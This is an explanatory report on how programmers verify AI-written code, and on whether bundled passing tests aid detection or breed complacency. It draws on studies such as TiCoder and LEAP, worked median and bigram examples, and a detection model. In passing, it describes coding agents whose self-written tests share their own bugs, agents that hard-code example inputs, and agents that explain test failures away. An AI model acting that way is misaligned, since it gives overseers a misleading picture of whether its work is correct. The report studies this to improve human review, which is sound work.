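# How developers check AI-generated code, with and without accompanying tests

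## What it means to check generated code, and how studies measure it

AI coding assistants write programs from a request in ordinary language. The more autonomous ones, called coding agents, also edit files, run the code and return finished work, often with tests that the work passes. A person must then decide whether to accept the work, and may read the code line by line, try it on a few inputs, or only glance at the test results. Researchers in software engineering and human–computer interaction study this decision because AI now writes a large share of new code, and because the decision is a concrete, measurable example of a person overseeing an AI's work.

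Supplied tests could help, since a failed test gives the reviewer a reason to reject the program. They could also do harm, because a reviewer who sees that every test passed may look less closely at the code and miss a fault that the tests do not cover. Whether the tests help people catch wrong programs, or mainly make them more confident, depends on which effect is larger.

### Tests, assertions and oracles

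A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. Suppose a developer asks an assistant for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and receives this:

```python
def median(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]

def test_median():
    assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
    assert median([5]) == 5
```

The function sorts the list and takes the element at position `len(xs)//2`. The `//` operator divides and rounds down, and Python counts positions from zero. For [3, 1, 2], the sorted list is [1, 2, 3], the position is 1 and the result is 2. Each line that begins with `assert` is an assertion, which raises an error if its condition is false. Both assertions hold, so the test passes.

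On [1, 2, 3, 4] the function returns 3, but the correct median is 2.5, because the median of an even number of values is the mean of the two middle ones. The function is wrong for every list of even length whose two middle values differ, and neither assertion uses such a list. An error in a program that passes all the supplied checks is a silent defect. The *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), which covers the entry-level exam of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), lists as the first of its seven testing principles that tests can reveal defects but cannot prove their absence.

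An assertion about the median of [1, 2, 3, 4] needs a source for the correct answer, 2.5. That source is called the test oracle. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) reviewed 83 studies of oracles that language models write or act as, and sorted them by what would justify a verdict. For the median, the textbook definition and a separate implementation, such as the one in Python's standard library, both give 2.5. Running the delivered function and copying its output gives 3, and a test built on that value passes. Mughal and Bilal note that an oracle taken from the code itself catches later changes to the code but not existing bugs.

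Some oracles need no expected answer. A metamorphic relation compares the results of two related runs. For example, if every number in a list changes sign, the median should change sign too. The function returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] and −2 for [−1, −2, −3, −4], so at least one of the two results must be wrong.

The answer 3 would be correct if the request were for the "high median", which statisticians also use and which takes the larger of the two middle values. Python's standard library has a function for it. The inputs [3, 1, 2] and [5] give the same result for the median and the high median, so they cannot show which one the assistant chose. According to *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of test-driven work with language models, a test suite should distinguish between plausible but incompatible readings of a requirement.

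### Why an author's own tests are not independent evidence

The tests in the example came from the same assistant as the code. Such bundled tests are one kind of supplied check, meaning any tests the reviewer receives, whoever wrote them. Who wrote the tests matters because a programmer who did not think of even-length lists while writing the function will probably not think of them while writing its tests. ISTQB classes testing by the author as "no independence" and says outside testers are valuable because their biases differ from the author's. It also acknowledges that developers efficiently find many defects in their own code, so an author's tests are worth having even though they tend to miss the same cases as the code.

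Working separately does not fully prevent shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities write the same missile-defence program from one specification, without discussing it, and in 1984 ran each program on a million random inputs. More than one program failed on 1,255 of those inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict about 126 such inputs. One of the shared faults closely resembles the median error. The programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer left out the 180-degree case.

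Language models can also repeat a mistake because they generate each piece of text based on what came before, so faulty code can influence the tests a model writes after it. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They collected wrong programs from five models on three sets of Python tasks and discarded the ones that were easily exposed. Each model then wrote tests either in the same conversation as the faulty code or in a new one that contained only the task description. Tests from the same conversation caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. Neither the number of tests nor the share of lines they ran explained the difference.

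Their most likely explanation is the quality of the assertions. For example, a test that asserts `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3` runs the function on an input it gets wrong, but passes because the assertion expects the wrong answer, 3 instead of 2.5. In Konstantinou and colleagues' terms, the test triggers the fault without detecting it. A reviewer who skims the test sees an even-length case that appears to be handled.

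The models in that experiment were small, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Stronger agents do write tests that score well on the usual measures. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), tests written by three agents averaged 0.083 higher than human-written tests on mutation score, the share of small deliberate changes to a program that make at least one test fail. One of the three agents, Codex, scored slightly below the humans. But mutation score only measures how well tests detect changes to the existing code, which may already be wrong. Replacing `sorted(xs)` with `xs` in the median function makes the first assertion fail, which raises the suite's score even though the original function still has the even-length error.

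*FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which ten current agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, built software features in successive stages. The agents never saw the acceptance tests that decided whether each stage was correct. These hidden tests passed in 50.4% of all stages and in 52.7% of stages that ended with the agent's own test passing. Some failures occurred because agents built on their own earlier errors without noticing them, but a passing self-test added little information even when the previous stage was correct. Of the stages that followed a correct one, 71.3% of those with a passing self-test were correct, compared with 70.2% overall. Agents usually stop when their own tests pass, so both correct and incorrect work mostly end with a passing self-test, which does little to distinguish them.

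Independence is a matter of degree. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared models' failures on competitive programming problems and found that stronger models' failures were less correlated, so a second strong model might supply usefully different tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that when tests come from the same source as the code, users must check whether the tests capture what they wanted, in addition to checking the code. They regard this as shifting the reviewer's effort rather than reducing it.

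### Detection, acceptance and confidence

To study reviewers, researchers need programs they already know to be correct or wrong. The detection rate is the share of wrong programs that the reviewer rejects or repairs. The rest, which the reviewer accepts as correct, are false acceptances. A correct program that the reviewer rejects is a false rejection.

Studies need to count both missed defects and wrongly rejected correct code, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every defect. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) reports a test with AI models, rather than people, as reviewers. The test set has 65 planted defects and 69 harmless changes as controls. The models that found the most defects also wrongly rejected the most controls, up to 40 of the 69.

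Many studies instead report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. Wang and colleagues define how verifiable an agent's work is as the agreement between human and true verdicts, and offer accuracy as one way to measure it. But accuracy pools correct and wrong programs, so it can hide a change in how many wrong programs reviewers catch, which matters most here. Suppose reviewers check 100 programs, 20 of them wrong. Without tests, they catch 12 of the wrong programs and accept 64 of the 80 correct ones, for an accuracy of 76%. When every program comes with a passing test result, they accept more readily, catching only 6 wrong programs but accepting 76 correct ones. Accuracy rises to 82% even though detection falls from 60% to 30% and 14 wrong programs get through instead of 8. This happens more easily when wrong programs are rarer.

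Scrutiny is the reading, running and reasoning a reviewer does before reaching a verdict, beyond looking at the supplied result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on people working with a coding agent. They logged visible actions, such as returning to the requirements or running the code on one's own inputs, and recorded separately whether the participant had resolved the planted defect. They caution that scrutiny is hard to observe, because someone who is not touching the keyboard may be reading closely, and a long log may consist of routine clicks. Resolving a defect is also a stricter outcome than noticing it, since a participant can suspect a fault and fail to repair it.

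Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often that person is right. Someone who claims 90% confidence in each of 50 verdicts should be right about 45 times. Researchers often collect a rating from 1 to 5 instead, as Dissanayake and colleagues did. A 4 on this scale doesn't correspond to a particular probability, but the ratings can still show whether people are more confident in their right verdicts than in their wrong ones, which is often more useful to know.

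### When tests raise detection

A passing test result might lower scrutiny through automation complacency, which research on cockpits and control rooms describes as monitoring an automated system less than is warranted and missing a failure as a result. Complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links it to situations where other tasks compete for attention, and Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that reliability had no effect on how well people detected failures when monitoring was their only task.

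Tests help on balance if the faults they expose outweigh whatever reviewers stop noticing. Four quantities are enough to state this exactly:

- f is the share of wrong programs that the tests expose by failing.
- e is the share of those exposed programs that reviewers would have caught unaided.
- d0 is the detection rate on the remaining wrong programs, the silent defects, when reviewers see no tests.
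- d1 is the detection rate on the same silent defects when a passing result is on show.

Assume for now that every failed test leads to rejection. Without tests, reviewers catch a share *fe* + (1 − *f*)*d0* of all wrong programs. With tests they catch *f* + (1 − *f*)*d1*. Subtracting the first from the second, tests raise detection when

*f*(1 − *e*) > (1 − *f*)(*d0* − *d1*).

The left side is the gain from tests exposing wrong programs that reviewers would have missed, and the right side is the loss from reviewing everything else less closely.

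If 100 programs are wrong and f = 0.4, the tests can expose 40 of them. Without tests, reviewers catch 24 of those 40 (e = 0.6) and 24 of the other 60 (d0 = 0.4), for a total of 48. With tests, they reject all 40 exposed programs. If they check the other 60 as carefully as before, they still catch 24, for a total of 64. If d1 falls to 0.1, they catch only 6 of the 60, and the total of 46 is slightly worse than without tests. The total is the same with or without tests when d1 is about 0.13.

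So a decent test suite can make up for a considerable drop in scrutiny. The next table, which keeps e and d0 at the same values, shows that a weak suite cannot. Its middle rows use the 25% and 14% rates that Konstantinou and colleagues measured for hard faults and small models, so those rows are illustrations, not estimates for today's agents.

| Share of wrong programs the tests expose (f) | Caught per 100 without tests | Caught per 100 with tests, if scrutiny holds | Break-even d1 |
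|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 48 | 64 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 45 | 55 | 0.27 |
| 0.14 | 43 | 48 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 0.40 |

The last row is closer to practice than it looks. If an agent runs its own tests and repairs the code until they pass, the reviewer never sees a failure, and f is zero for the programs that arrive. The tests may well have improved the code, so that fewer wrong programs reach the reviewer. For the wrong programs that still do, passing tests will either leave detection unchanged or lower it, unless reading the tests helps the reviewer find the fault. For example, a reviewer who notices that both inputs in `test_median` have odd length has a good clue, and then d1 exceeds d0.

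We can also relax the assumption that reviewers reject every program that fails a test. If they reject only a share r of these programs, perhaps because the agent explains the failure away, the left side becomes *f*(*r* − *e*). With r = 0.9 in the worked example, the break-even d1 rises from 0.13 to 0.20.

A reviewer who is short of time can reasonably spend less of it on a program that has passed its tests. Suppose 20 of 100 programs are wrong, and 8 of those fail the tests while all the correct ones pass. Of the 92 programs that pass, 12 are wrong, so the share of wrong programs falls from 20% to 13%. Overtrust is relying on a passing result more than it warrants. If the tests catch none of the wrong programs, 20% of the programs that pass are still wrong, so any reliance on the result is overtrust.

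### The experiment that would measure the loss

Measuring d0 − d1 requires participants, whereas finding f only requires running the tests on a set of wrong programs. The direct way to measure d0 − d1 is to take a set of right and wrong programs and show each at random either with no tests or with a suite that it passes. The wrong programs must all be silent defects with respect to that suite, and an oracle independent of the suite must determine which programs are wrong. Each participant sees a given program only once, accepts, rejects or repairs it, and states their confidence. Instructions, time limits and the freedom to run the code stay the same in both conditions.

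Reviewers' detection rate on the wrong programs is d0 without tests and d1 with a passing result, for programs of the same difficulty. Their decisions on the correct programs show whether a passing result also reduces false rejections, a benefit to weigh against any lost detection. Dissanayake and colleagues supplied checks with every task, so their study measures d1 but not d0. A study could also measure e by adding wrong programs that the test suite exposes and showing them without tests.

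The share of wrong programs and the sample size could easily distort the result of such an experiment. If half the programs are wrong, participants soon learn to be suspicious, whereas a developer whose agent is usually right has had weeks to relax, so a short session may understate the loss. Distinguishing a detection rate of 0.4 from one of 0.13 at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power takes about 40 verdicts on silent defects in each condition. Distinguishing 0.4 from 0.3 takes about 350, and more if each participant gives several verdicts. This smaller difference matters because, according to the table, a drop of 0.1 is enough to cancel the benefit of a suite that exposes 14% of wrong programs.

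## How programmers check code that comes without tests

Programmers who receive only code have to find their own evidence that it works, and the quickest way is to look at it. *Grounded Copilot* (2022), an observational study of 20 programmers using GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, found that when they already knew what they wanted to write, they compared the suggestion with the code they had in mind, looking for an expected function call or control structure. One participant immediately rejected a suggestion built around a loop because they strongly preferred a recursive version, in which a function calls itself. This check takes seconds, but it mostly shows whether the code looks familiar. The faulty median function would pass, because most people expect such a function to sort the list and take the middle element.

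Slower checks include reading the code, running it, and spot-checking (comparing a few results with values known from elsewhere). In *Vibe Analysis* (2026), an interview study of 18 data visualization practitioners, eight said they looked for visible errors, five checked a few data points, and five compared statistics such as the minimum and maximum with the source data. Four ran the generated code and two read it. Among scientists, running the code seems to be the usual check. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of the answers mentioned it, and 2.8% mentioned a test suite. Someone who wants one chart can often judge the chart and ignore the code, but checking a single output isn't enough for a function that must handle new inputs.

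### Reading and running under observation

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used an eye tracker and a log of editor actions to record what programmers did, rather than relying on their own accounts as interviews and surveys do. The 28 participants, mostly students, had an average of 5.5 years of programming experience. They had 20 minutes for each of three Java tasks: a program that finds the path with the smallest sum through a grid of numbers, a calculator with buttons, and a system for managing a zoo. Copilot had written parts of each program, and the researchers had worded its prompts so that the code contained 12 representative errors. One error was that the code for creating a lion set the colour of its feathers.

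The participants had a document describing what each program should do. They could run the code, edit it and ask Copilot for help, but not search the web. In interviews afterwards, 11 of the 28 said they first read all the code to understand it. Some then traced the program's steps in their heads to narrow down where it went wrong. Participants also ran the programs about 7.5 times per task and added lines that print intermediate values. They used the debugger, which pauses a program so that they could step through it, about 2.4 times per task.

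The eye tracker showed that participants repeatedly switched between the code and the comments above it. Most of those comments were the prompts given to Copilot, so Tang and colleagues think participants were checking whether the code matched the request. If so, they were using the prompt as a test oracle.

In the grid task, four participants were puzzled while reading the code by a series of conditions in which Copilot had hard-coded the example from the instructions. Such code can return the right answer for the example and fail on every other grid, so running only the example gives a programmer no reason to suspect a problem.

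The researchers told half the participants that Copilot had written the code. Of the 14 they did not tell, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised this. The informed group repaired 57.7% of the errors, compared with 44.6% for the uninformed group (p = 0.042). Informed participants also reported more effort and spent longer looking steadily at the screen, 254 seconds per task compared with 207. They seemed to trace code and use Copilot more often, though the evidence for both is weaker (p = 0.078 and 0.093).

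The reason they did better is less clear. Tang and colleagues conclude that informed participants paid more attention to the prompts, and they did spend less time on the instruction document. But their reported ratio of time on code to time on comments was also higher, which, read literally, is evidence against that conclusion. With 14 people per group and many comparisons, the evidence for the improvement is only suggestive. If the improvement is real, one sentence about where the code came from changed how well people checked identical programs. A passing test result could just as easily change it, probably for the worse.

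The success rates count only repaired errors, so they understate how many errors people noticed. Because every generated part contained at least one error, the experiment could not measure how often people reject correct code. The logs in the paper date from autumn 2022, so the code came from an early version of Copilot.

### What extra reading time achieves

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the label in a more controlled way, with 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations. The participants reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, without tests. People had written all the code before Copilot existed, and the researchers planted faults in it. They labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and showed the prompt the tool had supposedly received. Some reviewers saw a given passage with the label,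 and others saw it without.

Reviewers looked longer at labelled code, by as much as 15 seconds, or 60%, on a 25-line passage. The label made little difference on very short passages. Reviewers' eyes jumped the same distance between fixations with or without the label, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as equal thoroughness. This measure is rough because a reviewer who carefully reads a passage twice may make jumps of the same length as one who reads it once. The researchers did not score which faults people found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

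Fourteen of the 32 said they used the prompt. Five treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it, seven read it as documentation of what the code did, and two did both. Only checking the code against the prompt can reveal that the code does something other than what the prompt asked for. Khojah and colleagues also cite a 2020 eye-tracking study by Bertram and others that hints at what reviewers do when tests are available. Reviewers in that study shifted their gaze from code to tests when a label said that a machine had written the change.

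*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how many errors people find by reading code. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method alone, produced another with a chat model, Qwen3-32B, and read only the description of a third. The experimenter then planted four or five small errors in each method, such as changing a plus sign to a minus, and asked participants to find them without running the code.

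| Code under review | Errors found | Average time | Marks on correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Produced with the chat model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

The last row of the table is the closest match to reviewing an agent's finished work. In that condition, participants missed a third of the errors, and about one in eight of their marks was wrong. They did better on their own code partly because they remembered it, and said this was how they had found 59% of those errors. Reviewers would probably score lower in practice than the table shows, because participants knew that each method contained errors. The figures are also shares of individual errors, and a reviewer who finds only one of several already has grounds to reject the program.

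Using the chat model cut the average programming time from about 25 minutes to under 15, but participants do not seem to have used the saved time for checking. At that stage they had two simple tests for each task. Of the 35 participants, 27 ran these tests on the generated code and 25 ran them on code they had written themselves. Ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described it as "tests pass, zap, done". Of 33 participants, 18 rated their understanding of the generated code the same as their understanding of their own.

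### An editor that shows what the code computes

Reading a program without running it means working out its values in one's head. A live programming editor does this work by running the program continuously and displaying the values beside the code. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, built one for Python, called LEAP, that also offers AI suggestions. One of their tasks was to find the most frequent pair of neighbouring letters in a string and, if several pairs tie, to return the one that comes first alphabetically. A suggestion might look like this:

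```python
def dominant_bigram(s):
    counts = {}
    for i in range(len(s) - 1):
        pair = s[i:i+2]
        counts[pair] = counts.get(pair, 0) + 1
    best = None
    for pair in counts:
        if best is None or counts[pair] >= counts[best]:
            best = pair
    return best
```

The first loop counts the pairs, and the second keeps the one with the highest count. On the string "agagctct", the function should return "ag", but it returns "ct". Both pairs occur twice, so "ct" looks reasonable, but "ag" comes first alphabetically. The error comes from the condition `>=`, which replaces the current best pair whenever a later one ties with it.

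A programmer who runs the function normally sees only "ct". A live editor also shows the counts in a box beside the code, where "ag" and "ct" are tied at 2. The values update immediately when the programmer edits the code.

Ferdowsi and colleagues gave eight participants this display. Nine others used the same editor without the display and could run the code with a button or add lines to print values. Fifteen of the 17 were students. Everyone had ten minutes for the letter-pair task and ten for a second task, which used the Python library pandas to compute statistics from a table about dogs and fill in missing values. Each task came with five AI suggestions, of which none were correct for the letter pairs and two were correct for the table.

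All the failed judgements came from the group without the display. In the letter-pair task, three of its nine members submitted a wrong program without noticing the error. Ferdowsi and colleagues call this over-reliance (a false acceptance in this report's terms). In the table task, three ran out of time before they finished judging the suggestions. The researchers call this under-reliance, but the three did not necessarily distrust the code. They were trying to check it and found that slow. One kept changing and rerunning print statements and lost track of which suggestions had looked promising.

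For each task alone, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in five (p = .206). The six failures came from five people, so five of the nine people without the display failed at least once, compared with none of the eight who had it. Chance would produce that difference only about 3% of the time, but the comparison was not planned and combines two kinds of failure. Eight people are also too few to show that the display prevents failures, because even if 30% of its users failed, a group of eight would have no failures about one time in 17.

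How people found the tie is more informative than the p-values. Five of the eight participants with the display noticed it in the intermediate values, and the other three found it with their own test cases or by reading. Of the three who missed it, one never ran the code, and the other two ran a single suggestion on the given input. One of these two said that reading the comments was a key reason for choosing that suggestion. Its opening comment described alphabetical tie-breaking, which the code did not do.

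The comments in Tang and colleagues' experiment were requests, so programmers could find a mismatch by comparing them with the code. Here the comment was part of the AI's suggestion and described behaviour that the code lacked. Anyone who took it as documentation would be less likely to look for the error.

The participants with the display spent less of their time reading the suggestions, a median of 14% compared with 30% in the table task (p = .02) and 25% compared with 37% in the letter-pair task (p = .14). Reading less did not make their judgements worse here, because they had better evidence to look at. In the table task they also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration. In the letter-pair task, workload did not differ significantly, and the participants with the display rated their own performance slightly worse. Ferdowsi and colleagues explain that some of them ran out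 of time while repairing an error and knew they had failed, whereas those who had accepted a wrong program did not know they had failed.

### Where run-time values differ from tests

Unlike comments, displayed values and test results come from running the program, so they are evidence of what it does on a particular input. A test also includes an expected answer. A live display shows "ct" without marking it as wrong, so the programmer has to remember the rule about ties, notice the equal counts and work out that the answer should be "ag".

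Checking the displayed values takes more effort than reading a pass or fail result, but a person who knows the rule the code should follow can recognise a wrong value even when tests bundled with the code share the model's mistake. The display also shows no overall pass result.

Automatic feedback can make programmers more confident without making them more accurate. *Does Task Complexity Moderate the Benefits of Liveness?* (Rein, Ramson and colleagues, 2024) found that live tools helped 37 programmers debug human-written code faster. It also describes an earlier experiment with 29 participants in which automatic feedback helped on one debugging task and hurt on another, with no overall effect on accuracy, although people who received it felt more confident that they understood the problems. Ferdowsi and colleagues did not find this pattern in their experiment. Participants without the display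 were more confident about the letter-pair task, where three of them were wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The programmer must also choose the inputs, and an input that exposes an error may not expose a faulty repair. Suppose someone sees the tie and changes `>=` to `>`, so that the function keeps the first of the tied pairs. The display changes to "ag", which is correct. But on "ctctagag", the repaired function incorrectly returns "ct", because that pair comes first in the string.

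Inspecting the output values can be a nearly complete check of a one-off calculation, where only one input matters, but it covers only one case of a general function. Participants seem to have taken this into account. They thought the table task's code only had to work on the table in front of them, and moved quickly from reading it to looking at the displayed values. They expected the letter-pair function to handle any string, and spent more time reading it.

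Both approaches become harder with larger programs. The experiments used small tasks, and live displays need a complete program that runs, suitable inputs and someone willing to look through what can be a long list of values. A coding agent may change many files at once, and few reviewers could read all of them as closely as these participants read a single function. The percentages from these experiments therefore do not apply to agents' work. But people probably still use quicker checks more often, a pattern that Ferdowsi and colleagues also point to in earlier research. The assistant can make checking quicker by proposing the inputs and expected answers and asking the programmer only whether they are right, as in the experiment in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024).

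## Generated tests put to the programmer as questions

To answer a question about a test, a programmer needs to know only what the program should do on one input. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, built an assistant called TiCoder on this idea and tested it in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*.

TiCoder's running example is a request from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks. The function should return True if a string contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore. The benchmark's own solution accepts exactly two sequences, as in "aa_bb". The request does not make this limit clear, so a model may write a program that also accepts "aa_bb_cc". Before showing any code, TiCoder asks the programmer whether the function should return True for "aa_bb_cc".

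### How TiCoder chooses a question

The model first writes a batch of candidate programs. It then writes tests from a separate prompt that has a placeholder instead of the function's code. The tests therefore cannot copy bugs from the candidates; such copying was the problem Konstantinou and colleagues measured. TiCoder then runs every test on every candidate.

The best question is one that splits the candidates evenly, because either answer then removes about half of them. If G⁺ is the set of candidates that pass test *t* and G⁻ the set that fail it, the test's score is

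*s*(*t*) = min(|G⁺|, |G⁻|) / max(|G⁺|, |G⁻|),

or 0 if both sets are empty. An even split scores 1, and a test on which all candidates agree scores 0. The paper's example has three candidates and three tests. With concrete strings filled in, it looks like this:

| Candidate | "Hello_world" gives True | "aa_bb_cc" gives True | "aa_bb" gives True |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: also accepts a capital first letter and a third sequence | passes | passes | passes |
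| B: also accepts a third sequence | fails | passes | passes |
| C: correct | fails | fails | passes |
| Score of the test | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The programmer can answer that a test should pass, that it should fail, or that the request leaves the behaviour undefined. "Should pass" removes the candidates that fail the test, and "should fail" removes those that pass it. In this example, rejecting the "aa_bb_cc" test removes both A and B, but rejecting the "Hello_world" test removes only A, so TiCoder would need a second question.

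After a fixed number of questions, or when it runs out of tests, TiCoder returns the approved tests and the surviving candidates. It orders the candidates by how many of the model's tests they pass. Before the first question, A ranks first and C last, because two of the three tests specify the wrong answer.

The score leaves out candidates that crash, which can waste a question. For one MBPP task, the top-ranked test called the function on an empty list. Of 80 candidates, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, for a score of 8/11. But the benchmark's own solution also crashes on an empty list, so the right answer was "undefined", which removes no candidates.

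A more serious limit is that a test scores above 0 only if the candidate programs disagree on it. Suppose every candidate for the median function returns the middle element of the sorted list. A test that expects 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4] fails on all of them, so it scores 0, the same as a test that they all pass. Asking the programmer about this test would expose the error, but TiCoder's ranking gives it no priority.

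### The experiment with 15 programmers

Of the 15 participants, 11 had more than five years of Python experience and five rarely or never used AI programming assistants. *Intent Formalization* (2026), which summarizes the experiment, calls them professional developers, but the original participant list shows that nine of them were in academia.

Each participant had up to 15 minutes for each of three tasks. One was the underscore function, another was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, and the third was to find the largest product of neighbouring numbers that form an increasing run. For the experiment, the researchers reworded the underscore request to ask clearly for two sequences and a single underscore. The results therefore show how well people check code against a clear request, but provide little evidence on whether the questions help them settle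 an unclear one.

Every task came with five programs: four wrong ones written by GPT-3.5 and a correct one taken from the benchmark. Participants could run the programs but not edit them. They had to say whether any of the programs was correct and, if so, which one. They used a different assistant for each task:

- The first showed all five programs and no tests.
- The second showed two tests, asked whether each should pass or fail, and removed the programs that contradicted the answers.
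- The third showed the same test inputs without the expected outputs, asked the participant to supply them, and removed programs in the same way.

Participants who answered both questions correctly had three or four programs left. Participants counted as correct only if they answered the tests correctly and picked the right program, so they had more ways to fail when using the assistants with tests.

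| Average | No tests | Judging a test | Supplying the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (share of tasks) | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Time (seconds) | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Workload (out of 100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Confidence (out of 20) | 13.5 | 15.92 | 15.88 |

Only the improvement from 0.40 to 0.84 was statistically significant (p = 0.001). Workload, which combines five ratings including confidence, fell significantly with both kinds of question (p = 0.007 and 0.012). The differences in time were not significant, and people who took longer were no more likely to be correct.

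Participants' confidence did not differ significantly either. It was almost identical for the two assistants with tests, although participants were correct in 84% of tasks with one and 64% with the other. Answering questions about tests may make people feel more certain whether or not they answer well. Checking this would require a comparison of confidence in right and wrong answers, which Fakhoury and colleagues do not report.

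The reported shares of correct answers, 0.84 and 0.64, are not multiples of one fifteenth, as they would have to be if 15 people had used each assistant once. Fakhoury and colleagues present them as results of a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for differences between people and tasks, so they could be model estimates. But they look more like plain averages over groups of unequal size. Eleven correct out of 13 is 0.846 and 11 out of 17 is 0.647, which match the reported figures if the last digit was dropped rather than rounded. The times and ratings fit the same group sizes, and 15, 13 and 17 add up to the 45 tasks that participants completed. Fakhoury and colleagues say that each assistant was used equally often, which would put five people in each combination of task and assistant, but they also report that one such group split exactly in half, which is impossible with five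 people.

With these reconstructed counts, an exact test of the main result (6 of 15 against 11 of 13) gives p ≈ 0.02, though it does not account for the same people having used all the assistants. The improvement is probably real, but changing two or three answers would noticeably change it. Between the two assistants with tests, p is about 0.4, so the experiment does not show that judging a test works better than supplying the output.

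### Judging an answer and supplying one

The individual mistakes still suggest that supplying the expected output is harder than checking it. In the missing-number task, one test used the list [1, 2, 4, 6] and correctly expected 0. Everyone who saw the expected output agreed with it. When the assistant hid it, half the participants answered 0 and half answered 3, the first gap inside the list. Those who answered 3 had apparently forgotten that counting starts from 0.

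Seeing the right answer may simply have reminded participants of the rule. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that they might also have accepted 3 if the test had shown it. In the underscore task, everyone rejected a test that expected True for "Hello_world", but the capital letter makes that mistake easy to see. Programmers often fail to catch subtler wrong assertions.

*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference between choosing an answer and supplying one. Its 18 participants, all computer science students, answered questions to help a tool pick the right program for transforming data or for editing and searching images. Their answers were correct 88.5% of the time when they chose from written descriptions of what the program should do, but 64.1% of the time when they had to give the output for a particular input.

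The answer format does not fully explain the gap. It was small for tables (94% against 87%), even though supplying the output meant typing out a whole table. The gap was largest for image search (92% against 58%), where participants overlooked or misidentified objects in the pictures. They did not have to identify objects when answering the written questions. An assistant that asks about tests would presumably also benefit from using inputs small enough to work out in one's head.

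### What a wrong answer costs

TiCoder treats every answer as certain. If a programmer approves a test with a wrong expected output, TiCoder discards every correct program, because they all fail that test. Rejecting a correct test has the same effect, because every correct program passes it. The programmer can then succeed only by noticing that none of the remaining programs is right. TiCoder also keeps approved tests for checking later versions of the code, so a mistaken approval leaves behind both a wrong program and a wrong test that it passes.

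Asking more questions removes more wrong programs but also increases the risk that a wrong answer removes the correct ones. If each answer is right with probability *a*, independently of the others, the correct programs remain after *m* questions with probability *a*ᵐ. At Barnaby and colleagues' rate of 88.5%, that probability is 78% after two questions and 54% after five. At the 64.1% rate, it is 41% and 11%. The two rates come from different kinds of questions, so these figures only illustrate how quickly errors add up. Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a question. *ConAIR* (2024), a similar system in which users correct test results without checking the code, has the same weakness, since a wrong correction can mislead the model.

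In the TiCoder paper's benchmark tests, a simulated user answered every question correctly, so the results are an upper bound on what real users would achieve. On MBPP, one pass-or-fail answer raised the share of tasks solved by GPT-4-32k's top program from 67% to 82%.

An assistant can also lower a candidate's weight after a conflicting answer instead of discarding it. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) did this for database queries in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*. They multiplied each candidate's weight by the probability that a person would give that answer if the candidate were correct, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two candidates start at 0.5 each and people answer correctly 90% of the time. One mistaken answer lowers the correct candidate to 0.1, whereas TiCoder's rule would discard it. A correct answer to the next question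 brings it back to 0.5, and another raises it to 0.9.

In a study by Zhong and colleagues, 11 people who could not program saw a tiny database and chose the right result from a list. One request asked for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query found the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returned any name that appeared on both lists. If Alice Jones has only a dog and Alice Smith has only a cat, it wrongly returns "Alice". The error is easy to spot in the result, but even experts may miss it in the query. After up to three questions per participant, the method picked the correct query for 75% of 240 requests, compared with 59% for the model alone. The database experts who originally wrote the queries had also been right 75% of the time.

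### Fewer programs or better judgement

TiCoder's questions also shorten the list of programs, which makes the right one easier to find even for someone who has learned nothing from the tests. For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose each participant either recognises the correct program or guesses at random. To be right 40% of the time with five programs, a quarter of them must recognise it, since 0.25 + 0.75/5 = 0.40. With only three programs left, participants of the same ability would be right 50% of the time, which would account for 10 of the 44 percentage points.

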